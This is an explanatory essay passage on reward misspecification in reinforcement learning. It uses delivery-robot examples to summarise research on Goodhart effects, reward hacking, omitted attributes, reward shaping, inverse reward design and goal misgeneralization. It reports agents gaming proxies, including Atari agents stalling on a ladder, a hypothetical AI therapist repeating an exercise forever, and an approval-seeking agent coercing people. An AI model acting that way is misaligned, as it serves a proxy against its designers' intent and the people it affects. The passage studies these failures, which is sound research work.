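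For longer tasks, J_r(π) is the sum of r over all situations and actions, each weighted by how often π reaches it (with later visits discounted). Both brackets are therefore sums of errors, weighted by the visits of π* in the first and of π̂ in the second. If the error never exceeds ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2, compared with a total of 10 for a policy that earned 1 at every step. A small average error on the training data doesn't guarantee this bound, and the designer can't check the error in the situations π̂ reaches in advance, since nobody knows which those are until the agent has optimised the proxy.

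A robot can come to make a large error in two ways. The building may change, for example if somebody puts up the exit sign after training. Or the building may stay the same, with the sign there all along, and the robot finds it only when it gets better at searching for high estimates.

### Optimising harder in the same building

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this effect in thousands of small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each one, they drew a true reward function at random and made ten proxies by blending in more and more of a second random function. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

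That figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail, because a designer's proxy is not a random blend. Karwowski and colleagues' explanation for the fall is more useful, and a robot with three choices can illustrate it. Each hour the robot goes to a dock with a dim lamp, goes to one with a bright lamp, or stays in the hall. The dim dock gives 1 unit of charge and the bright dock gives 0.4. The proxy is brightness, which is 0.5 at the dim dock and 1 at the bright one. The hall has neither charge nor light.

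| Share of time at dim dock, bright dock, hall | Average brightness | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The possible ways of dividing the time form a triangle, with one corner for each place. In a larger environment, the possible visit frequencies form a many-sided solid with flat faces. Any reward function is a direction in this space, and two reward functions rank all policies identically only if the angle between their directions is zero. In the three-place example, the angle between the brightness and charge rewards is about 67°.

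The robot starts in the middle of the triangle. The steepest way to raise brightness is to swap time in the hall for time at the bright dock, which also raises charge. The first stretch of the path always raises the true reward when the angle is below 90°. Once the robot has no hall time left, it has reached an edge of the triangle. It can then raise brightness further only by moving along the edge, swapping time at the dim dock for time at the bright one, which lowers its charge. In larger environments, the path reaches one boundary after another and turns at each, and any turn may lead in a direction that lowers the true reward. This risk is smaller when the angle is small, and it grows as optimisation continues.

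Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, that length is 0.71, so θ = 67° gives a threshold of 0.65. The gain is 0.71 on the way to the edge and 0.35 along it, so training stops at the edge, where the robot's charge is 0.60. This is the highest charge on the training path, but the robot would get 1.0 by always using the dim dock.

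The rule prevented a fall in all of their experiments, but it stops as soon as some reward function within the angle θ would begin to fall, even if the true one would keep rising. If the bright dock actually gave 1.5 units, for example, continuing along the edge would have raised the charge from 1.33 to 1.5. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule also relies on θ being right. A designer who believed the angle was below 30° would let the charge fall to 0.40. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive checks of the true reward, which seems feasible for battery charge but much harder for a goal that nobody can measure.

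### Proxies that can't mislead

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by finding a proxy that is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises one score while lowering the other. The example given is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean and earns a fixed reward for each room it cleans.

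| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Choice that the two rank in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen |

A proxy can therefore leave out a room, or ignore differences between rooms, as long as what it ignores is never worth more than what it counts. But this condition may not be enough if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. In the first row, cleaning the attic one time in ten would then score 0.1 on the proxy, while always cleaning the kitchen would score 0. The true rewards are 0.1 and 1, so the pair becomes hackable.

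Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may choose from all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because the result holds for any set that contains all the small variations on some policy. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this last result, showing that it fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on a single line.

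Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy scores low on the proxy but earns a very high true reward, even if the agent is unlikely to find that policy, as an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. Hackability therefore means only that optimising the proxy could go wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Brightness is hackable even by this definition. If the reference policy picks among the three places at random, brightness and charge have a correlation of 0.4, but maximising brightness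 gives a charge of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for choosing at random.

Rewarding the resource itself doesn't remove the danger for an agent that plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to world models, with one reward function and two accounts of what each action leads to. It proves that any world model that ranks policies even slightly differently from reality will reverse the order of some pair, apart from degenerate cases and provided the agent can choose from a rich enough set. However, the reversals can be small. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions, measured as the most probability it can misplace in any one step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then the model can't reverse two policies by more than ε in both rankings if

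1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. With δ = 0.001, such reversals are limited to about 0.1 out of a possible total of 10 for a horizon of 10 steps, and to about 10 out of 100 for a horizon of 100 steps. A joule robot that plans ten times further with the same model can therefore make mistakes a hundred times larger, or ten times larger as a share of the possible total.

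### Leaving something out of the reward

Many proxies accurately measure some things the designer values but omit others. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case as a world with L attributes. More of any attribute is better, but they can't all be high at once because resources are limited. The agent's reward depends on fewer than L of them.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the proxy is the sum of those two. The table shows one possible path, assuming no attribute can go below 0.

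| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Early on, the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, which is a good trade. It keeps trading even after the losses outweigh the gains, because the losses don't reduce its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower one of them further to raise something it is rewarded for.

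Their main theorem gives a condition under which this is disastrous. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of states that the resource limit allows and that have at least that much utility is compact. Here this means roughly that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Then only the floor under the omitted attributes limits the harm, and a low enough floor lets the agent push utility below any given level. This holds however the agent searches.

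In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), a philosophical critique, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. His example has two valued features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can go below 0, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if the starting point is (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it is (2, 2), even though the example satisfies compactness. The theorem describes what would happen if beauty could fall low enough, but here it cannot fall below 0.

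Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If an S-shaped curve maps x + y to values between 0 and 1, the condition no longer holds. But the ranking of states stays the same, so maximising happiness does as much harm as before, judged by that ranking.

Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If it holds, maximising the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, (2, 2) and (3, 3), because the best state has x and y both at about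 3.32, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3).

The new conditions apply to more cases and assume less about how precisely anyone can measure value. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. The earlier theorem already shows that the omitted features end at their minimum, so the condition adds only that this outcome is worse than the present. It is mainly useful in practice, because a designer can ask whether the world would be worse than it is now if an omitted feature fell as low as it can go. Neither condition specifies how soon the harm arrives, and Neth points out that the results concern only the long run.

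The argument extends to proxies that merely correlate with the resource. Neth notes that the result about minimums requires the proxy to increase with what it measures, but what it measures need not have any value. Suppose a lamp and a charger shared a limited power supply, and a robot rewarded for brightness could divert the current. The robot would send all of the current to the lamp and leave none for the charger. The correlation between light and charge would disappear because the robot was optimising one of them.

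Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the agent to change the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. In the recommendation example this leaves utility at 16, because the starting point already uses the whole resource limit. The other is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the amount of the resource limit this uses. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes 0.07, so the designers should reward revenue and engagement. Midway all four are at 0.1, and the designers should stop. The guarantee for this method assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources. Neth also objects that anyone who could measure every sensitivity would hardly need a proxy. He prefers to optimise a proxy until things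 get worse, then stop and look for a better one. That requires less measurement, though it could fail if the harm takes years to appear.

### When the building changes

The proxy can also become a much less accurate measure of the resource without the agent optimising any harder, because the relation between the two has changed. To do well after such a change, the agent needs to know why they were correlated.

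Suppose a dock has power on 60% of days, and its lamp is lit on exactly those days. The dock gives a full charge when it has power, and a spare socket always gives 0.8 of a charge. The robot sees the lamp and chooses the dock when it is lit and the socket when it isn't. Everything the robot has seen fits two causal explanations: the power may light the lamp, or the charger may have a light sensor that switches it on when the lamp is lit. Now an electrician rewires the lamp so that it is always on, and tells the robot. If power lights the lamp, the lamp no longer shows whether the dock has power. The dock then gives 0.6 of a charge on average, so the robot should use the socket. If the lamp switches on the charger, the dock gives a full charge every day. A robot that has learned only that light goes with charge will choose the dock in both cases. In the first case, it gets 0.2 of a charge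 less per day on average than it would under the best possible policy, and this shortfall is called its regret.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this point. It considers an agent that must do well after any of a large set of changes, each altering one variable independently of the others, and after random mixtures of those changes. For almost all tasks, someone who knew the agent's best choice after every change could reconstruct the causal relations and probabilities among all the variables that influence its utility. An agent that always makes the best choice must therefore have learned that information in some form. If its regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to the regret.

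The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one option to the other. Suppose the robot's camera is covered and somebody guarantees the dock's power with a known probability q. The dock is then worth q + 0.6(1 − q), which equals the socket's 0.8 when q = 0.5. A robot that always chooses well will switch to the dock there. An observer who sees the switch at q = 0.5 and knows that the socket gives 0.8 can work out that the dock has power on 60% of ordinary days.

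An agent that has learned only a correlate must therefore do badly after some of these changes. The theorem doesn't identify which ones, and the agent may do well after many of them. More training of the same kind may not help, because the agent can't learn whether lamp or power causes the other from days on which they agree, however many there are. The training has to include cases where the two differ, as the few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun.

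Richens and Everitt's proof covers only decisions that don't affect the variables on which utility depends, which leaves out most reinforcement learning. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect them, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). That paper considers agents that aren't told which environment they are in, so any knowledge of the world has to be in their memory of what has happened. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that can pursue many different goals, and recovers the environment's true dynamics from their behaviour. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement further, so that an agent need only do well on average and may act at random. It also finds that, as an exception, an agent whose goals never extend beyond the next step doesn't need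 an accurate model. For example, a robot already at the dock's doorway can manage with a fixed reaction.

None of these results determines the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as given and prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. A robot that values light could therefore know that power lights the lamp and that the electrician has fixed the lamp on, and still go to the dock with no regret under its own utility function.

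## Choosing what to reward

Better knowledge can't make up for a badly chosen reward, and rewarding the resource itself isn't always safe. Charge is only a means of delivering parcels, so a designer who rewards charge for its own sake is rewarding a proxy for deliveries, even if the meter is accurate.

### A dock worth staying at

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how harmful this can be. In terms of the delivery robots, the first state is a queue for a busy dock, where a robot that tries to move on finds the dock free with probability ε each minute. The second is the dock, where each minute of charging costs the designer 1 in electricity. The third is a delivery worth M, after which the robot returns to the queue. The true rewards are therefore 0, −1 and M. A robot can stay in the queue or at the dock for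 any length of time.

Let ε = 1/100 and M = 100. A robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 minutes in the queue, one at the dock and one delivering. It earns 99 in 102 minutes, or 0.97 per minute, the best possible average. A robot that stays at the dock earns −1 per minute, the worst possible.

Suppose the designer encourages charging and gives a reward of b, instead of −1, for each minute at the dock. Moving on earns (b + 100)/102 per minute and staying earns b, so staying is better when b exceeds 100/101, or about 0.99. A charging reward of 1% of the reward for a delivery is enough to keep the robot at the dock permanently.

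This mistake is easy to make because a robot at the dock really is in a valuable position. Its next two minutes bring −1 and 100, whereas two average minutes bring 1.94. Measured against the queue, the value V\* of being at the dock is therefore 97.06, and the value of being at a delivery is 99.03. Marklund and colleagues define a proxy r̂ as conflating reward with value to degree β, between 0 and 1, if

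c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + βV\*

for some constants k and c, with c above 0. The constants don't matter to the agent, because shifting a reward function or stretching it leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. The table takes c = 1 and k = 0.

| Degree β | Proxy reward at dock | Proxy reward for delivery | Proxy average if it moves on | Proxy average if it stays at dock | True average of the robot's choice |
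|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 99.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 0.03 | 1.94 | 99.97 | 1.00 | 1.94 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 8.81 | 99.90 | 1.07 | 8.81 | −1 |

Between 2% and 3%, the robot's behaviour switches from the best possible to the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof requires M above 9/β², which is 10,000 when β = 0.03, but the table shows that M = 100 can be enough.

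The "slight" conflation may be larger than it sounds. The dock's value is 97 and its reward is −1, so mixing in 3% of the value raises the reward there by almost 3. The theorem also covers only this environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can easily remain in states with high value and low reward. They leave a general proof to future work.

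One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI gets some reward for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, its most rewarding policy may be to repeat the one-minute exercise forever.

### Learning the reward from people's choices

Designers often fit a reward function to people's choices instead of writing one by hand. They show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and assume that people tend to choose the clip with more total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. A person will prefer a clip of a robot reaching the dock to one of a robot still in the queue, although neither robot has delivered anything.

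Marklund and colleagues model such a person as adding the value of a clip's last state to the rewards within it. If each clip is a single move and both start from the same state, the rewards cancel and only the values at the end differ. The program treats this difference as a difference in reward, so the r̂ it learns equals V\* plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1. The learned reward for a delivery is only 1.97 higher than for a minute at the dock. With ε = 1/100, the resulting policy is the worst possible for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to fail in the same way.

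Marklund and colleagues believe this happened when Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues think a second error may have contributed in this case, because the learned reward seemed to count nearly catching the suspect as a success.

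*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to include the value of the last state in the model of how people choose. The program can then fit reward and value as separate functions. The queue example suggests why this could work. If the program knows the values and the transition probabilities, it can subtract the average value of the next state from each state's value. This gives 97.06 − 99.03 = −1.97 for the dock, 99.03 − 0 = 99.03 for a delivery, and 0 − 0.01 × 97.06 = −0.97 for the queue. These are the true rewards, each lowered by 0.97, so they rank policies correctly.

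The subtraction works only if people are right about what leads to what. If they wrongly believed that polishing the lamp led to more deliveries, they would choose clips of robots polishing it, and the program would infer that they liked polished lamps.

### Paying for progress

A designer may still want to reward charging, because a robot that gets nothing until its first delivery may take a long time to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds to the true reward a bonus for each move from s to s′:

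F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The queue example averages reward over time without discounting, so γ is 1 and the bonus is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the potentials are 0 for the queue, 97 for the dock and 99 for a delivery, the robot gets a bonus of 97 when it reaches the dock, 2 when it goes on to deliver and −99 when it returns to the queue. These bonuses add up to 0 over the loop. Staying at the dock gives a bonus of 97 − 97 = 0 each minute, so the robot receives only the true reward of −1 and has a reason to move on. By contrast, a reward for being at the dock is added again every minute the robot stays there.

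With discounting, the bonuses cancel over the agent's whole future. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they don't cancel within each loop. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the dock, a robot from the queue gets 9 on arrival and −1 for every later step it stays. Discounted, those losses total 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, which equals the arrival bonus.

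The potentials don't have to be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), poorly chosen potentials may slow learning but don't change the ranking of policies, provided that every state in which a task can end has a potential of 0. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures to such rewards. In one from 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination but not penalized for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Giving a bonus only once would prevent endless circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a single bonus can change which path an agent prefers. For example, a robot might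 make a detour to a dock it didn't need.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what the bonus does to a learner. An agent that gets the bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with the potentials as its first estimates of value. The temporal-difference error shows why. If the first agent's estimates are lower than the second's by Φ, its error is

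r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right side is the second agent's error. So a potential is an initial guess about value, which experience can overwrite. The designer's beliefs about which means are useful go into the value function, leaving only the ends in the reward function.

Keeping the best policy the same doesn't guarantee good behaviour during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with a limited view to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. On the lava grid, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest open route to the goal, but a potential based on straight-line distance gave no clear benefit. In another 20 runs, which rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps back, none of the agents learned the task. The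 researchers calculated that an agent could step back and forth between two squares for a discounted total reward of about 2, comparable to what it would get for reaching the goal.

The lava caused a subtler problem. Falling into it ends the task, so its potential must be 0. The other squares had negative potentials that rose towards 0 near the goal. Halfway across, a step into the lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Falling in is never the best policy, because the discounted bonuses add up to the same total however the task ends. But an agent early in training has not learned this, and the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in the lava at that stage. Some agents with the shortest-route potential also got stuck in loops on the wall grid, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could only partly rule out the possible causes.

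The guarantee also rules out some useful rewards, such as the one that kept Sorg and colleagues' bird exploring.

### Stopping at a set point

Another way to keep a robot from staying at the dock is to reward it for approaching a set point, such as 80% charge, instead of for gaining as much energy as possible. Once the battery reaches 80%, more charging brings no reward. Duriez and colleagues used this kind of reward to imitate animals meeting a bodily need, so their work is little evidence that a set point would restrain a capable robot.

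The drive formula, D(H) − D(H′), is closely related to Ng and colleagues' bonus. If the potential of each state is −D, the reward for a fall in drive equals the bonus plus a small penalty for the drive that remains:

D(H) − D(H′) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)D(H′)

A designer can add a reward for reducing drive to a reward for deliveries without distorting the robot's choices very much. Suppose drive is the squared distance of the battery level from 80, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a delivery takes the battery from 80 to 60. The robot loses 400 in reward on the trip and gains 400 by recharging on the next step, so its discounted loss is 400 − 0.99 × 400 = 4. A reward of 100 for the delivery easily outweighs that loss. If the reward at each step were instead the negative of the drive, the robot would lose 400 on the trip and recover none of it by recharging, so it would never leave.

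The set point doesn't help if the robot gets no reward for deliveries. Its safest policy is then to sit at the dock at exactly 80%, since every delivery would move its charge away from the target. Charge is still only a means to making deliveries, and limiting how much of it the robot seeks doesn't make delivery a goal.

A set point also gives the system no reason to preserve what the designer leaves out, though it removes the pressure to sacrifice it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example, the designers could set targets of 5 for revenue and 5 for engagement. The system would have no reason to push either one higher, and if it gave up no more than it needed to, diversity and well-being would also end at 5, for a true utility of 20. But it would score just as well if it let diversity and well-being fall to 0. True utility would then be 10, which is worse than the 14.14 reached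 without any targets.

A set point doesn't limit effort either. If the robot is rewarded for staying near 80% and plans far ahead, it can always make staying there a little more certain, for example by keeping other robots away from the dock.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular surroundings in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017 that an agent should take this into account and treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They called the method inverse reward design. In outline, the agent calculates

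P(r | r̂, E) ∝ P(r̂ | r, E) × P(r)

where r̂ is the written reward, r is a possible intended reward, and E is the environment that the designer had in mind. The factor P(r̂ | r, E) is high if maximising r̂ in that environment would have served r well, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work where they expect to use them.

For the lamp robot, E is the training floor, where the lamp was always on the working dock. "Reach the lamp" would have worked equally well there whether the designer wanted light or charge, so if the robot considered both equally likely beforehand, it still does. Somebody then moves the lamp to the dead dock. The table also includes a spare socket with a small lamp, and the option of asking the designer at a penalty of 0.1.

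| Option | Score if light was intended | Score if charge was intended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| South dock (lamp, no power) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| North dock (power, no lamp) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spare socket with a small lamp | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then go to the right dock | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A robot that took the written reward literally would go to the south dock. This one asks, and uses the spare socket if nobody answers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) reports that the original method has avoided problems such as negative side effects, and extends it by letting the system choose what to ask the designer. Van Roy makes a similar point with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold might have ended better if the genie had asked whether he meant food as well.

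The method requires the intended reward to be among those the agent considers. If "charge" were missing from the list, the robot would be certain that the designer wanted light. The method also needs a realistic account of how designers choose rewards, and the experts whom Booth and colleagues observed did not choose rewards in a way that a simple formula would predict.

In the discussion of his 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives further reasons to doubt the wider family of methods that infer what a person wants. One is that it is difficult to find which part of a learned world model represents a human or human values. Another is that an agent defers to people only while it has something to learn from them. Once it is sure what the designer wanted, it has no reason to ask again, even if it is wrong. Byrnes also suspects that algorithms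 compatible with this approach would be less powerful than those he expects people to build.

### Training where the goals come apart

A correct reward function can still produce the wrong goal if the right and wrong goals rarely call for different behavior in training. The designer can try to fix this by changing the training situations. *CoinRun* agents learned to seek the coin once it was placed randomly in 2% of their training levels, but a designer may not know in advance which levels to add.

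*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests a method that automatically searches for situations where the proxy and the goal differ. Suppose a mouse is being trained to find cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 mazes out of 100. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score may leave it with the wrong goal. The method instead lets an adversary choose the mazes with the highest regret, meaning the largest shortfall from the best possible score. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and can be as high as 1 when it isn't. The adversary therefore keeps choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it.

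The adversary has to maximise regret, not minimise the mouse's score. Otherwise it could choose mazes where no mouse could reach the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from them.

In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its score will also be within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels, even if some levels were rare at first. The experiments compared minimizing worst-case regret with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels of three grid games.

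| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of revealing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were revealing. The strongest version also edited levels to produce similar ones and calculated the best possible score exactly. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing.

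Outside small games, nobody can calculate the best possible score exactly, so a more practical version used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. In keys and chests, this made the level-editing method do worse than ordinary training. The revealing levels contain few chests, so an agent rarely scores well there by chance, and the adversary underestimates how much better it could have done. If no revealing levels exist at the start, the adversary can't find any unless its edits can create them.

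The method also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels. The lamp robot's reward is not, so the method would make that robot worse. Its regret is highest where it fails to reach the lamp, so the adversary would choose floors with the lamp in odd places, including on dead docks, until the robot pursued the lamp everywhere.

### Correcting the reward later

If the reward may be wrong in unforeseen situations, the designer can keep revising it while the agent works. In the sodium model, a slow change in the body similarly corrects the expected benefit of a salty taste.

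A planning robot could use its meter in the same way. Suppose the reward for the lamp starts at 1 and, after each visit, the meter moves it halfway towards the charge gained. If the dock is dead, the reward falls to 0.5 after the first visit and 0.25 after the second. If the robot knows of a socket that reliably provides 0.4 of a charge, it gives up on the lamp after two wasted trips. But if its battery holds enough for only one trip, it runs out of charge before the reward falls below 0.4.

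In their Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they had frozen the human feedback, and concluded that a person who keeps giving feedback during training can prevent it in these games. But losing a game does almost no harm, and a person watching the screen can see that the agent is stuck on a ladder. Continued feedback is less reliable when one mistake does lasting damage, or when nobody can observe the failure, as with the beetles and the beer bottles.

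Correcting problems one at a time may also never end. Marklund and colleagues expect that a company would notice and fix an AI therapist that repeated the one-minute exercise. But the therapist might then settle on another intermediate step, which would need another fix. If the corrections come from people's choices between clips, each correction can again confuse means with ends.

### Reward functions as a subject of study

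Each of these methods solves part of the problem, and Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that the problem deserves its own field. He says the reward function is a tiny part of an agent's code but has a massive effect on what the agent does. If a programmer reverses the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same learning algorithm becomes an expert at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience. Researchers interested in AI study how the brain learns from reward but mostly neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain most of the brain's reward function.

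His main question is which reward function would lead a powerful agent to care about people's welfare for its own sake, and he argues that nobody knows. His example is a penalty for lying. The penalty can apply only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Detected lies are therefore a proxy for dishonesty, just as a measurement of charge is a proxy for the charge itself.

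Byrnes finds it hopeful that the human reward system produces compassion, at least sometimes. A companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, proposes one mechanism, using fear of spiders as an introductory example. Evolution could build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that a person only knows is nearby. If a spider were unpleasant only when seen, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain trains a predictor when the spider is visible, and that this predictor can then trigger a real negative reward when the person only thinks about the spider. The predictor stops learning when the spider is out of sight, so closing their eyes doesn't teach it that the danger has gone. He thinks compassion works similarly, with a predictor that learns only in the presence of other people but responds to the thought of them suffering far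 away.

A robot could have a similar predictor of charging that learned only while a technician was checking the battery. Pressing the button on the gauge would not look like charging to the predictor, and the resulting false reading would not retrain it. However, a capable planner might still find something unlike charging that the predictor wrongly classified as charging.

His claim of neglect seems too strong for reward design in general, since engineers have studied shaping for decades. But *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them, which supports his view that researchers give the choice of reward too little thought. His claim is more convincing for his narrower question about welfare.

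A more basic objection is that even a well-designed reward may not determine the goal an agent learns. Byrnes accepts this, and gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug. Taking it would produce a strong reward, but their learned values lead them to refuse. Some people with an addiction even take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which in his terms is editing their own reward function. This is a success for the person, but a programmer whose agent did the same would have lost control of what the agent was learning.

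He therefore treats designing a reward function and designing an agent's motivation as separate problems. If a designer could write the intended motivation perfectly in code, they could put that code straight into the agent's planner and wouldn't need a reward function. A reward function is useful when the designer can't do that and has to rely on learning to produce the motivation.

The designer must still decide how long the agent should keep learning. Byrnes warns that if an agent's values keep adjusting to its reward, they may come to fit the reward's errors too. For example, an agent rewarded for human approval might learn to force people to approve. If the adjustment stops early, the agent keeps the values it has learned so far, which depend on the order of its experiences and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes thinks stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude.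 He finds it more promising to pause only some updates in some situations, as he believes the brain does with compassion, but he has no general solution.
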